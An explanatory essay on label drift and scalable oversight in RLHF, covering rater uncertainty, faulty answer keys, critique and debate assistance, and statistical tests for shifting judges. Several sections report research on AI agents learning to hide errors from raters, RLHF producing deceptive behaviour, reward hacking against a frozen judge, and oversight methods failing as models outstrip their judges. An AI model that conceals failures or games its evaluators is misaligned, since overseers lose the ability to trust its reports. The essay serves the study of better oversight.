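Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report covers 14 batches of preference data, with 1,418,091 comparisons in all, collected as the model improved. Raters said how much better their chosen answer was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The share of ratings in this lowest category rose dramatically over time, while the share of strong preferences fell. The report attributes this to raters increasingly having to choose between two equally good answers.

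That is probably part of it, but the task was also getting harder. Meta had asked raters to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones. The average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Some raters may have been unsure because they missed a real difference between two answers. Meta's scale put "negligibly better" and "unsure" in the same category, so we can't use the ratings to distinguish the two explanations.

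Meta's reward model agreed with the raters on 79.1% of the pairs where they called one answer significantly better, and on 54.5% of the pairs in the lowest category, which includes "unsure". We'd expect accuracy near 50% if the answers were equally good, but also if the raters had missed errors and guessed, so the accuracy doesn't show which happened. Meta could have found out by giving specialists a sample of the "unsure" pairs and plenty of time to check them.

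Meta kept making the prompts harder for its next model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it also trained only on pairs where raters called one answer "better" or "significantly better". Discarding the pairs that raters found similar removes many random guesses. But a rater who is convinced by a confident, wrong answer may well call it significantly better, so the most misleading labels could remain in the training data.

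### When the answer key is wrong

When a question has a definite answer, developers can check a model's answer against a reference solution instead of relying on a rater's impression. But people write the reference solutions, and they also make mistakes.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from leading experts. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly. The researchers had at first marked several of these answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution every time. In these cases, the experts abandoned their original judgments once they had better evidence.

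A small error rate in the answer key matters much more when the model is good. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 questions, and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's and never match them. A weak model that is right half the time gets 525 answers marked wrong, of which 25 were right. A strong model that is right 98% of the time gets 69 marked wrong, of which 49 were right. With the same key, the chance that a "wrong" mark is undeserved rises from 5% to 71%.

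Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the automatic grader, and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for the tension in a rope because the model wrote P/(3√6) and the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts, so the 308 cases aren't a random sample of model errors. Such a review can only raise the score, because it never finds a wrong answer that matches a wrong key. The CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter physics, gives less biased evidence because the physicists checked all 50 questions. They found faults in 30. After they repaired 29 and dropped the other, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score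 rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Errors can also go unnoticed in well-known material. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that an AI model found several errors in the questions and official solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, which people then confirmed. Nobody appeared to have pointed out these errors publicly, although other researchers had already used the same material to grade models.

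Ansari and colleagues warn that training against flawed answer keys can penalise correct reasoning. In the example with 1,000 questions, most of the strong model's penalties would be for right answers. The model could raise its score by learning to imitate the experts' typical mistakes.

### When raters see only part of what happened

More time and expertise help only if the rater has the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see an incomplete record of what an AI agent did. For each record, the rater estimates the average value of what the agent might have done, giving more weight to likelier possibilities, and then compares these averages. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but the scores measure how good the work looks to the rater, which may differ from its actual quality.

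In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that a rater reads. If a package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time. An agent that reports errors honestly averages 1, and one that hides them averages 0.5. But suppose raters who see a silent log think there is only a 10% chance that it hides a failure, and that otherwise the agent made no attempt. They value that log at −0.5, so the agent that hides errors appears to average 2.75. RLHF will then train the agent to hide errors, unless raters think that at least 80% of silent logs conceal a failure.

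Suspicious raters create a different problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so raters suspect that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read, because the log proves that it did the work. Lang and colleagues show that, if each course of events always produces the same record, a policy that is optimal according to the raters' feedback but not in reality must, compared with a truly optimal policy, make raters overestimate its work more, sacrifice real value so that they underestimate its work less, or both. They cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) as evidence that RLHF can produce deceptive behaviour when evaluators have limited time.

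Could a developer who knew exactly what raters believed work backwards to the true values? Let G list the true value of every possible course of events, and let the matrix B contain the rater's beliefs, with one row for each record the rater might see. The rater's choices depend only on the product BG. If some change G′ satisfies

B × G′ = 0

then G and G + G′ lead to the same choices, and no amount of feedback can tell them apart. Lang and colleagues assume that the value of a course of events is the sum of rewards for the states along the way, so only changes that are also sums of this kind matter. If the only such change is zero, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant. Otherwise it doesn't.

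In the installation example, even a perfect model of the raters' beliefs doesn't reveal how much they value each kind of success. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If raters think the two cases are equally likely, they value the log at 6 when both are worth 6, but also when a success with error messages left on is worth 2 and one with them switched off is worth 10. A developer who inferred the second pair of values would train the agent to hide errors.

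In the example with long logs, the true values can be recovered. Only one change to them would leave every choice the same, and the assumption that they are a sum of rewards for separate states rules it out.

Lang and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated raters with known beliefs. In four versions of the two examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best action, while a method that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback hadn't determined the true values. They proved that when the feedback does determine the values, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But real raters differ in what they believe, and nobody can write down a probability for everything an agent might have done. Fuller records of what the agent did would avoid much of this difficulty.

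### When is checking easier than producing?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than producing. Levent Alpöge, who wrote the proof with Anthropic's Claude, released it on 20 November 2026. It is 17,374,215 lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fukui recounts that several independently written checkers accepted the proof within about a day, before anyone had written out the full argument for human readers.

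For a proof in Lean, d is practically 1. Length, tone and the author's reputation don't affect the checker. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but it is usually far shorter than its proof, and many people can examine it before anyone tries to prove it. In this case, the statement was already in Lean's public library.

Fukui's experience shows how much this can help with a flawed proof. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had submitted a long paper on magic squares to a journal. The reviewer suspected a subtle mistake but didn't look for it, because few specialists would be willing to, and suggested using Lean instead. Fukui spent months translating the argument into Lean with the help of AI agents, and found that he had never proved one essential step.

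Naito leaves fields with mechanical checks out of his argument about overloaded reviewers for the same reason. Most work can't be checked mechanically, and some work only appears to be checkable that way. Chandra and colleagues asked for physics problems with solutions that were "simple to verify but difficult to guess". The solutions were simple to verify because an expert had already solved the problems. Without a known answer, a physicist might need most of a day to check a result that cost Astra less than $3 to produce. Software tests are easy to run, but a program can pass them all and still have a security hole that nobody thought to test for.

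Checking an answer can be too hard for a rater even when it is easier than producing one. If a person would need 100 hours to write a proof and five hours to check it, checking is 20 times faster, but a rater with ten minutes will still miss most of the errors. As models take on longer tasks, the time needed to produce an answer and the time needed to check it can both grow while the rater still has ten minutes.

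The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch of problems, an incorrect proof could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an openly incomplete proof got zero for correctness. This gives AI systems a reason not to submit a proof that merely looks right, but the penalty applies only if the referees find the error.

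## Does assisted judging give a stable target?

If raters miss errors because they lack time or expertise, developers can try to give them more of both. Scalable oversight is meant to bring their verdicts closer to the informed judgement. Most experiments test this by asking people questions with known answers and counting how often they answer correctly.

In the earlier example with hidden errors, raters spotted the error in a long program 20% of the time. They always chose the better program when they spotted the error and 30% of the time when they missed it, so they chose it 44% of the time. If an assistant raised the chance of spotting the error to 60%, raters would choose the better program 72% of the time. The learned score difference would rise from −0.2 to 0.9, and training would stop favouring the faulty program.

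### Critiques written by AI

A critic is a model that reads an answer and lists the flaws it finds. The rater can then check a few specific claims instead of searching the whole answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that critiques helped people notice more flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they also wrote more helpful critiques.

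In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested critiques on 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators. The graduates answered English reading questions that were too hard for most of them, and got 34% right on their own. They got 59% right when they saw two answers from a small language model, and 67% when they also saw two critiques of those answers by the same model.

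The critiques helped less on hard mathematics questions, where accuracy rose from 53% to 56% with the small model and from 69% to 70% with a larger one. The larger gain in reading amounts to only five more correct answers if that test had 64 questions, as the study's other tests did. Having the model also criticise its own critiques lowered accuracy in all three tests.

Critics can also mislead. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic at OpenAI that caught more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors using the critic wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer false problems than the critic alone.

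How much an assistant helps people judge depends on what it shows them as well as how accurate it is. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better than unaided people if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong, so they did not do significantly better overall.

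Help can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for reviewing the work of AI agents. People found errors faster with it and felt surer of their decisions, but their accuracy hardly changed.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

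*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. In one group, people chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, where a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

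Accuracy started below 50% in the debate group partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after the debate is about 48% to 68%. We can therefore be fairly confident that debate corrected some false beliefs, but less confident that it made judges more accurate than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

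*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate gave a smaller gain of 6.9% for claims about COVID-19, and that a single adviser again didn't help. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate in their fact-checking experiment, and it didn't improve accuracy.

Results with AI judges are mixed too. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its tests on code and logic puzzles, a critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.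 Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a developer might get most of the gain from a single critique.

Debate can also slow overoptimisation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems, with a smaller, frozen model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its verdicts became less reliable as training went on, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell. When a critic also argued against each solution, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The policy's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the known answers. The experiment involved no human judges.

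### Splitting a task into parts

Someone who can't judge a long report may still be able to check one date or one calculation in it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine parts each. People without special expertise answered the parts the model was unsure of, and the model then combined all the answers. On 122 questions where the model had been least confident, the combined answers were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working alone.

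That average combines very different results for different types of question. Accuracy rose from 32% to 49% on factual questions that people could look up, and from 35% to 54% on questions about long texts. On graduate-level science questions it fell from 36% to 17%. On questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively, it fell to zero. The model had split a conversation about gardening, for example, into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. Without the deception questions, average accuracy would have risen from 25% to 31%.

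Some of the remaining errors may have come from the model's final step, after people had judged the parts correctly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as an open question which tasks can be usefully split and how to keep the evaluation's purpose intact.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead divides the judging by field of expertise. Suppose a patient has one of four possible diagnoses, each from a different medical specialty. Perhaps no single doctor can say which is right, but a cardiologist may be able to rule out the heart.

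For each question, the method picks one of the K possible answers at random and asks the expert in that field whether it is correct. A "yes" gives the right answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the choice was random, every wrong answer was equally likely to be ruled out.

Developers can estimate an AI's accuracy from the "no" answers alone. Let A be the AI's accuracy, and let q be the share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out answer. If the AI is right, it always avoids that answer. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the expert ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

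1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose experts rule out one of four diagnoses for each of 300 patients, and the AI picks the ruled-out diagnosis 30 times. Then q is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The experts catch about a third of the AI's mistakes, so if they caught 30, the AI probably made about 90.

Ruling out an answer provides less information than giving the right one. In this example, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 right answers. For the same precision, developers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out answers as right answers, which is 3.9 times as many here. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, they would need 71 times as many.

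Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on several benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, a model scored 78.0% on the full set of known answers. Estimates from 300 ruled-out answers averaged 77.0%, with a typical standard deviation of 8 points. Combining 300 right answers with more than 300 ruled-out ones gave 78.0% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the right answers alone. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries, estimates from ruled-out answers were too noisy to be useful.

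The researchers also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of combining language models. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed systems on all three benchmarks.

No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out answers from the known correct answers, so they couldn't measure how often a cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease. In the example with 300 patients, the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61% if only 5% of the ruled-out diagnoses were actually correct and the experts' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

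The method has a major advantage when models are improving. The experts judge the question without seeing the AI's answer, so a more persuasive answer can't mislead them, and developers can reuse the same labels for every later model. But the method requires a fixed list of possible answers, exactly one of which is right, so it can't be used to decide which of two essays is better.

### Why assistance moves the target

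To help a rater catch a missed error, a critique must change the rater's verdict on the same answer. If the recorded input doesn't include the critique, this is a deliberate concept shift. The rater's informed judgement hasn't changed, but the recorded verdict has moved closer to it.

McAleese and colleagues' results suggest that the change can be large. They ran their critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered its rating. When a second person rated such "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

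Mixing labels made with and without help can therefore mislead a reward model. Suppose 30% of an old model's answers and 20% of a new model's contain a serious flaw. Raters judge the old answers unaided, catch 30% of the flaws, and accept 91% of the answers. They judge the new answers with a critic's help, catch 80% of the flaws, and accept 84% of the answers. A reward model trained on both sets of labels would learn that the new answers are worse, even though fewer of them are flawed.

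Importance weighting can't fix this, because it changes only how much each old label counts. Using only comparisons doesn't fix it either, because a critique that exposes a flaw in one answer lowers only that answer's score. In the example with long programs, pooling equal numbers of labels made with and without help would give an estimate that 58% of raters prefer the better program, which is true of neither group.

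Recording which assistant each rater used would make this a covariate shift, as recording raters' experience did earlier. But no old label was made with the new assistant, so reweighting the old labels would not correct for the shift. Developers need a sample of answers that raters judge both with and without the assistant.

A single average adjustment wouldn't be enough, because assistance affects some answers more than others. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, evidence raised accuracy by 8 points on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had misjudged, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance.

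A later round of the same experiment showed that a bridge can also become outdated. By then, the pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. An adjustment based on the earlier round would have been wrong, even though the sentences were the same.

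The target can also move during training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge was frozen but the critic kept learning alongside the policy. The same solution could get a different verdict later in training because the judge would read a different critique.

These movements may get smaller. If successive assistants raise the chance of spotting the hidden error from 20% to 60%, 80% and 90%, the share of raters who choose the better program rises from 44% to 72%, 86% and 93%. Each increase is half the previous one, so labels made with a recent assistant need less correction than older labels. The increases shrink like this only if assistants improve faster than errors become harder to find.

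Raters could agree more without getting closer to the informed judgement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper can't show whether the critique helped people see the paper's real quality or drew them all towards the same opinion.

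### Will assistance keep up?

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some difficult judgements will remain however finely people split a task. Its example is AI agents that research whether the next AI system is safe. Human reviewers might judge every study correctly and still draw the wrong overall conclusion, because the studies may share a mistake. If five studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all five are is about 0.03% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine such evidence.

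They still consider scalable oversight one of the two leading approaches. The other is to train models on tasks people can judge and rely on them to generalise to harder ones. Their objection also matters less for many ordinary preference labels, since a rater comparing two programs may need to know only that one has a security hole. Models increasingly produce long reports that weigh many pieces of evidence, and the objection matters most for these.

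The assistants may also be biased. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. If raters rely on an assistant that favours its own answers, their labels will probably favour those answers too, and hiring more raters won't remove the bias. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but add new ones.

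Showing people the evidence without the assistant's opinion might reduce this problem. Using several different models might also help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven AI judges drawn from different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, though that drop could be due to chance. Different models may still share some biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

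An assistant that works today may fail as the gap between judge and policy grows. Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 using four games in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger. A chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, keeps each gap small but adds chances to fail. If each step works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all five steps in a five-step chain work only 59% of the time.

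Better assistance can partly close this gap. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, its verdicts became unreliable sooner, but another round of debate compensated. They also had to limit the length of critiques, because otherwise the critic won almost every debate by writing more. They could see these failures because every mathematics problem had a known answer. Developers who use debate to judge essays or research plans would have no known answers to check the verdicts against.

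## How can the shifts be told apart, and what should be done with old labels?

In the company example, raters accepted 84% of the old model's answers before they became stricter, and 54% of the new model's answers afterwards. To find out how much of this fall comes from the answers and how much from the raters, the company would ideally use a crossed design, in which old and new raters each judge old and new answers:

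| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old raters | 84% | 66% |
| New raters | 66% | 54% |

If the company changes the answers first, acceptance falls by 18 points, and changing the raters then lowers it by another 12. In the reverse order, the raters account for 18 points and the answers for 12. Both calculations are correct. The raters became stricter by 20 points on routine answers but only 10 on ambitious ones, so the change in raters lowers acceptance less once the model writes mostly ambitious answers. Because of this interaction, the total fall is 30 points, not the 36 that the two separate falls of 18 would add up to.

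Averaging over the two orders attributes 15 points to each cause. This average, called the Shapley value, is a convention for dividing the total between causes. A single step in the table is often more useful for practical decisions. For example, a company that can change its model but not its raters could gain 12 points by going back to the old mix of answers.

### When the old raters cannot come back

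The top right cell is usually empty, because nobody can ask the raters of 2023 to judge an answer from 2026. Rehiring the same people doesn't solve this, since their standards may have changed. But the company has the top left cell in its records, and it can fill the bottom row by having current raters judge a mix of saved old answers and new ones. The raters should get the original instructions and not be told which answers are old.

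The company can then estimate the missing cell by weighting the old labels, which gives 66%, as before. This use of importance weighting doesn't assume that raters have stayed the same, because it estimates what the old raters would have said. It still requires the old and new answers to overlap.

The left column is a direct test for concept shift, provided that the company allows for noise. Suppose the old raters accepted 336 of 400 randomly chosen old answers, and current raters accept 264 of the same 400. If 92 verdicts changed from "accept" to "reject" and 20 changed the other way, the acceptance rate fell by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 23 points. If 56 verdicts had changed in each direction, the total number of changes would still be 112, but there would be no evidence of a general shift.

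The old answers should be a random sample. If the company rechecked only answers that raters had once accepted, noise alone would make the raters look stricter, because those verdicts could only change to rejections.

Keswani and colleagues' design can also separate noise from a change of mind in individuals. They repeated six kidney decisions twice within each session as well as across sessions, and shuffled the layout so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Disagreement between a person's answers within a session gives a baseline for noise. If their answers differ much more often across sessions than within them, the person has probably changed their mind.

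### Frozen references and repeated controls

A company can keep some frozen references in its normal stream of ratings instead of running a separate study. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models from Chatbot Arena. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. The adjustment reduced the average trend in these votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The number of models with a significant upward trend fell from 17 to three, and one model had a significant downward trend after the adjustment.

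The adjustment worked because the drift was common to nearly all the models. That doesn't prove the raters caused the drift, since harder prompts would also have affected every model. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend fixed pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter reference.

References also need to resemble the answers whose ratings they are used to correct. In the company example, acceptance of the old answers fell by 18 points. Adding 18 points to the new model's 54% gives 72%, but the old raters would have accepted only 66%. If the company weights its references to match the new mix of 20% routine and 80% ambitious answers, the correction is 12 points, which gives 66%. The company should report both the 66%, which measures the new model by the old standard, and the 54%, which measures how satisfied people are now.

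Researchers can apply the same idea to each rater. They include an unchanged item, the control, in every round and calculate a difference in differences:

corrected gain = change in ratings of the system's outputs − change in ratings of the control

In Zhang and colleagues' study of research ideas, the corrected gain had a margin of error of about 0.6 points, mostly because each researcher rated only one control. If each had rated four, and the errors were independent, the margin would have been about 0.4. The team used one to avoid tiring people with a longer survey.

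They also suggest a design that doesn't need the correction. In the second round, researchers would rate ideas from the tuned system, ideas from an untuned one, and ideas chosen to go against the first-round ratings. They would judge all three sets at the same time and by the same standard, so a general rise or fall in strictness couldn't explain a difference between them.

### Do raters want more, or notice more?

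If raters judge a frozen reference more harshly than before, they may have a higher threshold or notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish the two. A company could take sound answers, insert an error into a copy of each, and show the two versions to different raters. A higher threshold would increase rejections of both versions, while better detection would increase rejections mainly of the flawed ones.

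Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people find a signal in noise, measures the ability to tell the two versions apart as

d′ = z(share of flawed answers rejected) − z(share of sound answers rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Here are some hypothetical results:

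| | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Later, with better detection | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, with worse detection | 31% | 16% | 0.5 |

The raters in the last row accept more answers overall, so they may look more lenient when they are actually missing flaws.

The company should plant flaws in both old and new answers. If d′ is unchanged on the old answers but lower on the new ones, the raters are as capable as before and the task has become harder. The crossed design can't show this because it contains only raters' verdicts, so it needs another row for informed judgement. Suppose specialists apply the current raters' standards but have a whole day for each answer, and they accept 64% of the old answers and 40% of the new. The raters' 66% would then be about right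 for the old answers, but their 54% would be 14 points too high for the new ones.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than a model's own mistakes, which can look plausible because the model is trained to produce good answers. A high d′ on planted flaws is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with specialists.

### Dividing up a reward model's errors

A company may notice that its reward model has become less accurate without knowing why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows how to divide the loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift. The method needs only the old labelled data and labels for a sample of the new inputs, so nobody has to judge the old answers again.

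Their method compares old and new labels on inputs that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new probabilities of an input x, its share of this common ground is proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The increase in error then has three parts. The first comes from moving from the old inputs to the shared ones under the old labels. The second comes from replacing the old labels with the new ones on the shared inputs. The third comes from moving from the shared inputs to the new ones under the new labels.

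Suppose the company's reward model predicts that raters will accept every answer, so its error is the share of answers they reject. The shared distribution is half routine and half ambitious inputs. The error starts at 16%, rises to 25% on the shared inputs, then to 40% with the new labels, and ends at 46% on the new inputs. Of the 30-point increase, the change in inputs therefore accounts for 9 + 6 = 15 points and the change in labels for the other 15. Cai and colleagues say the split between the two input terms is partly arbitrary, so it makes sense to add them. Here the result matches the average over the two orders in the crossed design.

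In practice, the method gets its weights from the same kind of classifier that importance weighting uses. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, each example's weight is the classifier's probability that the example came from the other dataset. The weights therefore can't exceed 1, whereas importance weights sometimes reach the millions.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that used census data to predict who had a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 of the 8.4 points lost to a difference in how people's recorded features related to employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. When they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so at least part of the apparent concept shift came from the missing variable.

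The method fails if the old and new inputs don't overlap. A good classifier could probably separate two language models' answers almost perfectly, which would mean almost no overlap. The company could instead describe each answer by a few features, such as topic, length and difficulty, but this can create an apparent concept shift. Cai and colleagues tested a training method on satellite images that makes the model's features for old and new images similar. It reduced the loss from changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss from changed labels given those features rose from about zero to 5.3, so the total hardly improved.

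### Has the product changed, or the judge?

Many companies now use a language model as a judge to score their product's outputs, and the vendor may update that model without notice. A fall in the scores could mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests which has changed by setting aside 200 answers with human ratings before monitoring begins. At every fifth item, the current judge scores one of these saved answers again. Changes to the product can't affect the saved answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

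The alarm works like a series of bets that the gap has moved, starting with a stake of 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alarm is at most 1%. There are ten such series, one for each direction of change in each of the five rating criteria, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the company looks.

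Ordinary statistical tests don't have this protection. Li repeated a standard test, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, after every new score on a saved answer. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. Similarly, a company that runs a 5% test on human ratings every week, with independent data each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

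Li's rule attributes a change to the judge if the saved answers set off an alarm before the product's scores do, or within a fixed number of items afterwards. If only the product's scores set off an alarm, the rule attributes the change to the product. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with a slightly more lenient one, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

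A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product appear worse. With a window of 300 items, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs, however, the product had also got worse. The rule attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together, so a change of judge can hide a real decline until the company sets a new baseline.

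The method also needs enough saved answers, scored often enough. In a test with an artificial change to the judge, Li used only 50 saved answers and scored one every 20 items. The product alarm usually went off first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

Li's test can't detect a change in people's standards. If people become stricter while the AI judge stays the same, the gap between its ratings and the old human ratings doesn't change, so the test doesn't flag a problem even though the judge no longer reflects what people think. Li recommends updating the human ratings periodically. Comparing the updated ratings with the originals would also show whether people's standards had changed.

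### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right use of old labels depends on what these checks find:

| Finding | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers get the same verdicts, and specialists agree with raters on old and new answers | Only the inputs have changed | Keep the old labels; weight them or label new answers |
| Old answers get lower ratings, but the same ones win comparisons | A higher threshold | Keep old comparisons; re-anchor or replace old ratings |
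| Different answers win the old comparisons | Changed criteria or a different mix of raters | Relabel, or weight by the variable that explains the change |
| Specialists find flaws in new answers that raters miss | The new answers are harder to judge | Keep old labels that specialists confirm; improve the judging of new answers |

More than one of these can apply at once, and the remedies can differ between kinds of answer.

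For covariate shift, the choice between weighting old data and collecting new data depends on whether the old data covers the target population. In another of Cai and colleagues' census tests, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. Weighting the data to match the general population raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, there were no older people to give more weight to, so the researchers collected new data from all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

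To correct for concept shift on a limited budget, a company should first relabel the types of answers whose stale labels cause the most error, which may not be the types whose acceptance has changed most. In the company example, acceptance fell by 20 points for routine answers and 10 for ambitious ones. But ambitious answers make up 80% of the new model's output, so their stale labels inflate the estimate of overall acceptance by 8 points, compared with 4 for routine answers. The company should therefore start with the ambitious answers.

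Converting old ratings into comparisons can sometimes make them usable again. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does this with the scores people give an AI agent's behaviour as they watch it. It compares scores only within a short consecutive stretch, on the assumption that a person's standard stays roughly constant over that stretch. It treats differences of less than 5% of the full range as no preference. Ten scores produce 45 comparisons, but these contain no more information than the original ten scores.

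The same method could give misleading results for a chatbot if the scores came from different prompts. A good answer to a hard question might get a lower score than a mediocre answer to an easy one. Comparing only answers to the same prompt would be safer.

If raters miss errors in the new answers, the company needs specialists, more time or better assistance. It should also relabel a sample of old answers with the same help, so that the two sets of labels can be compared.

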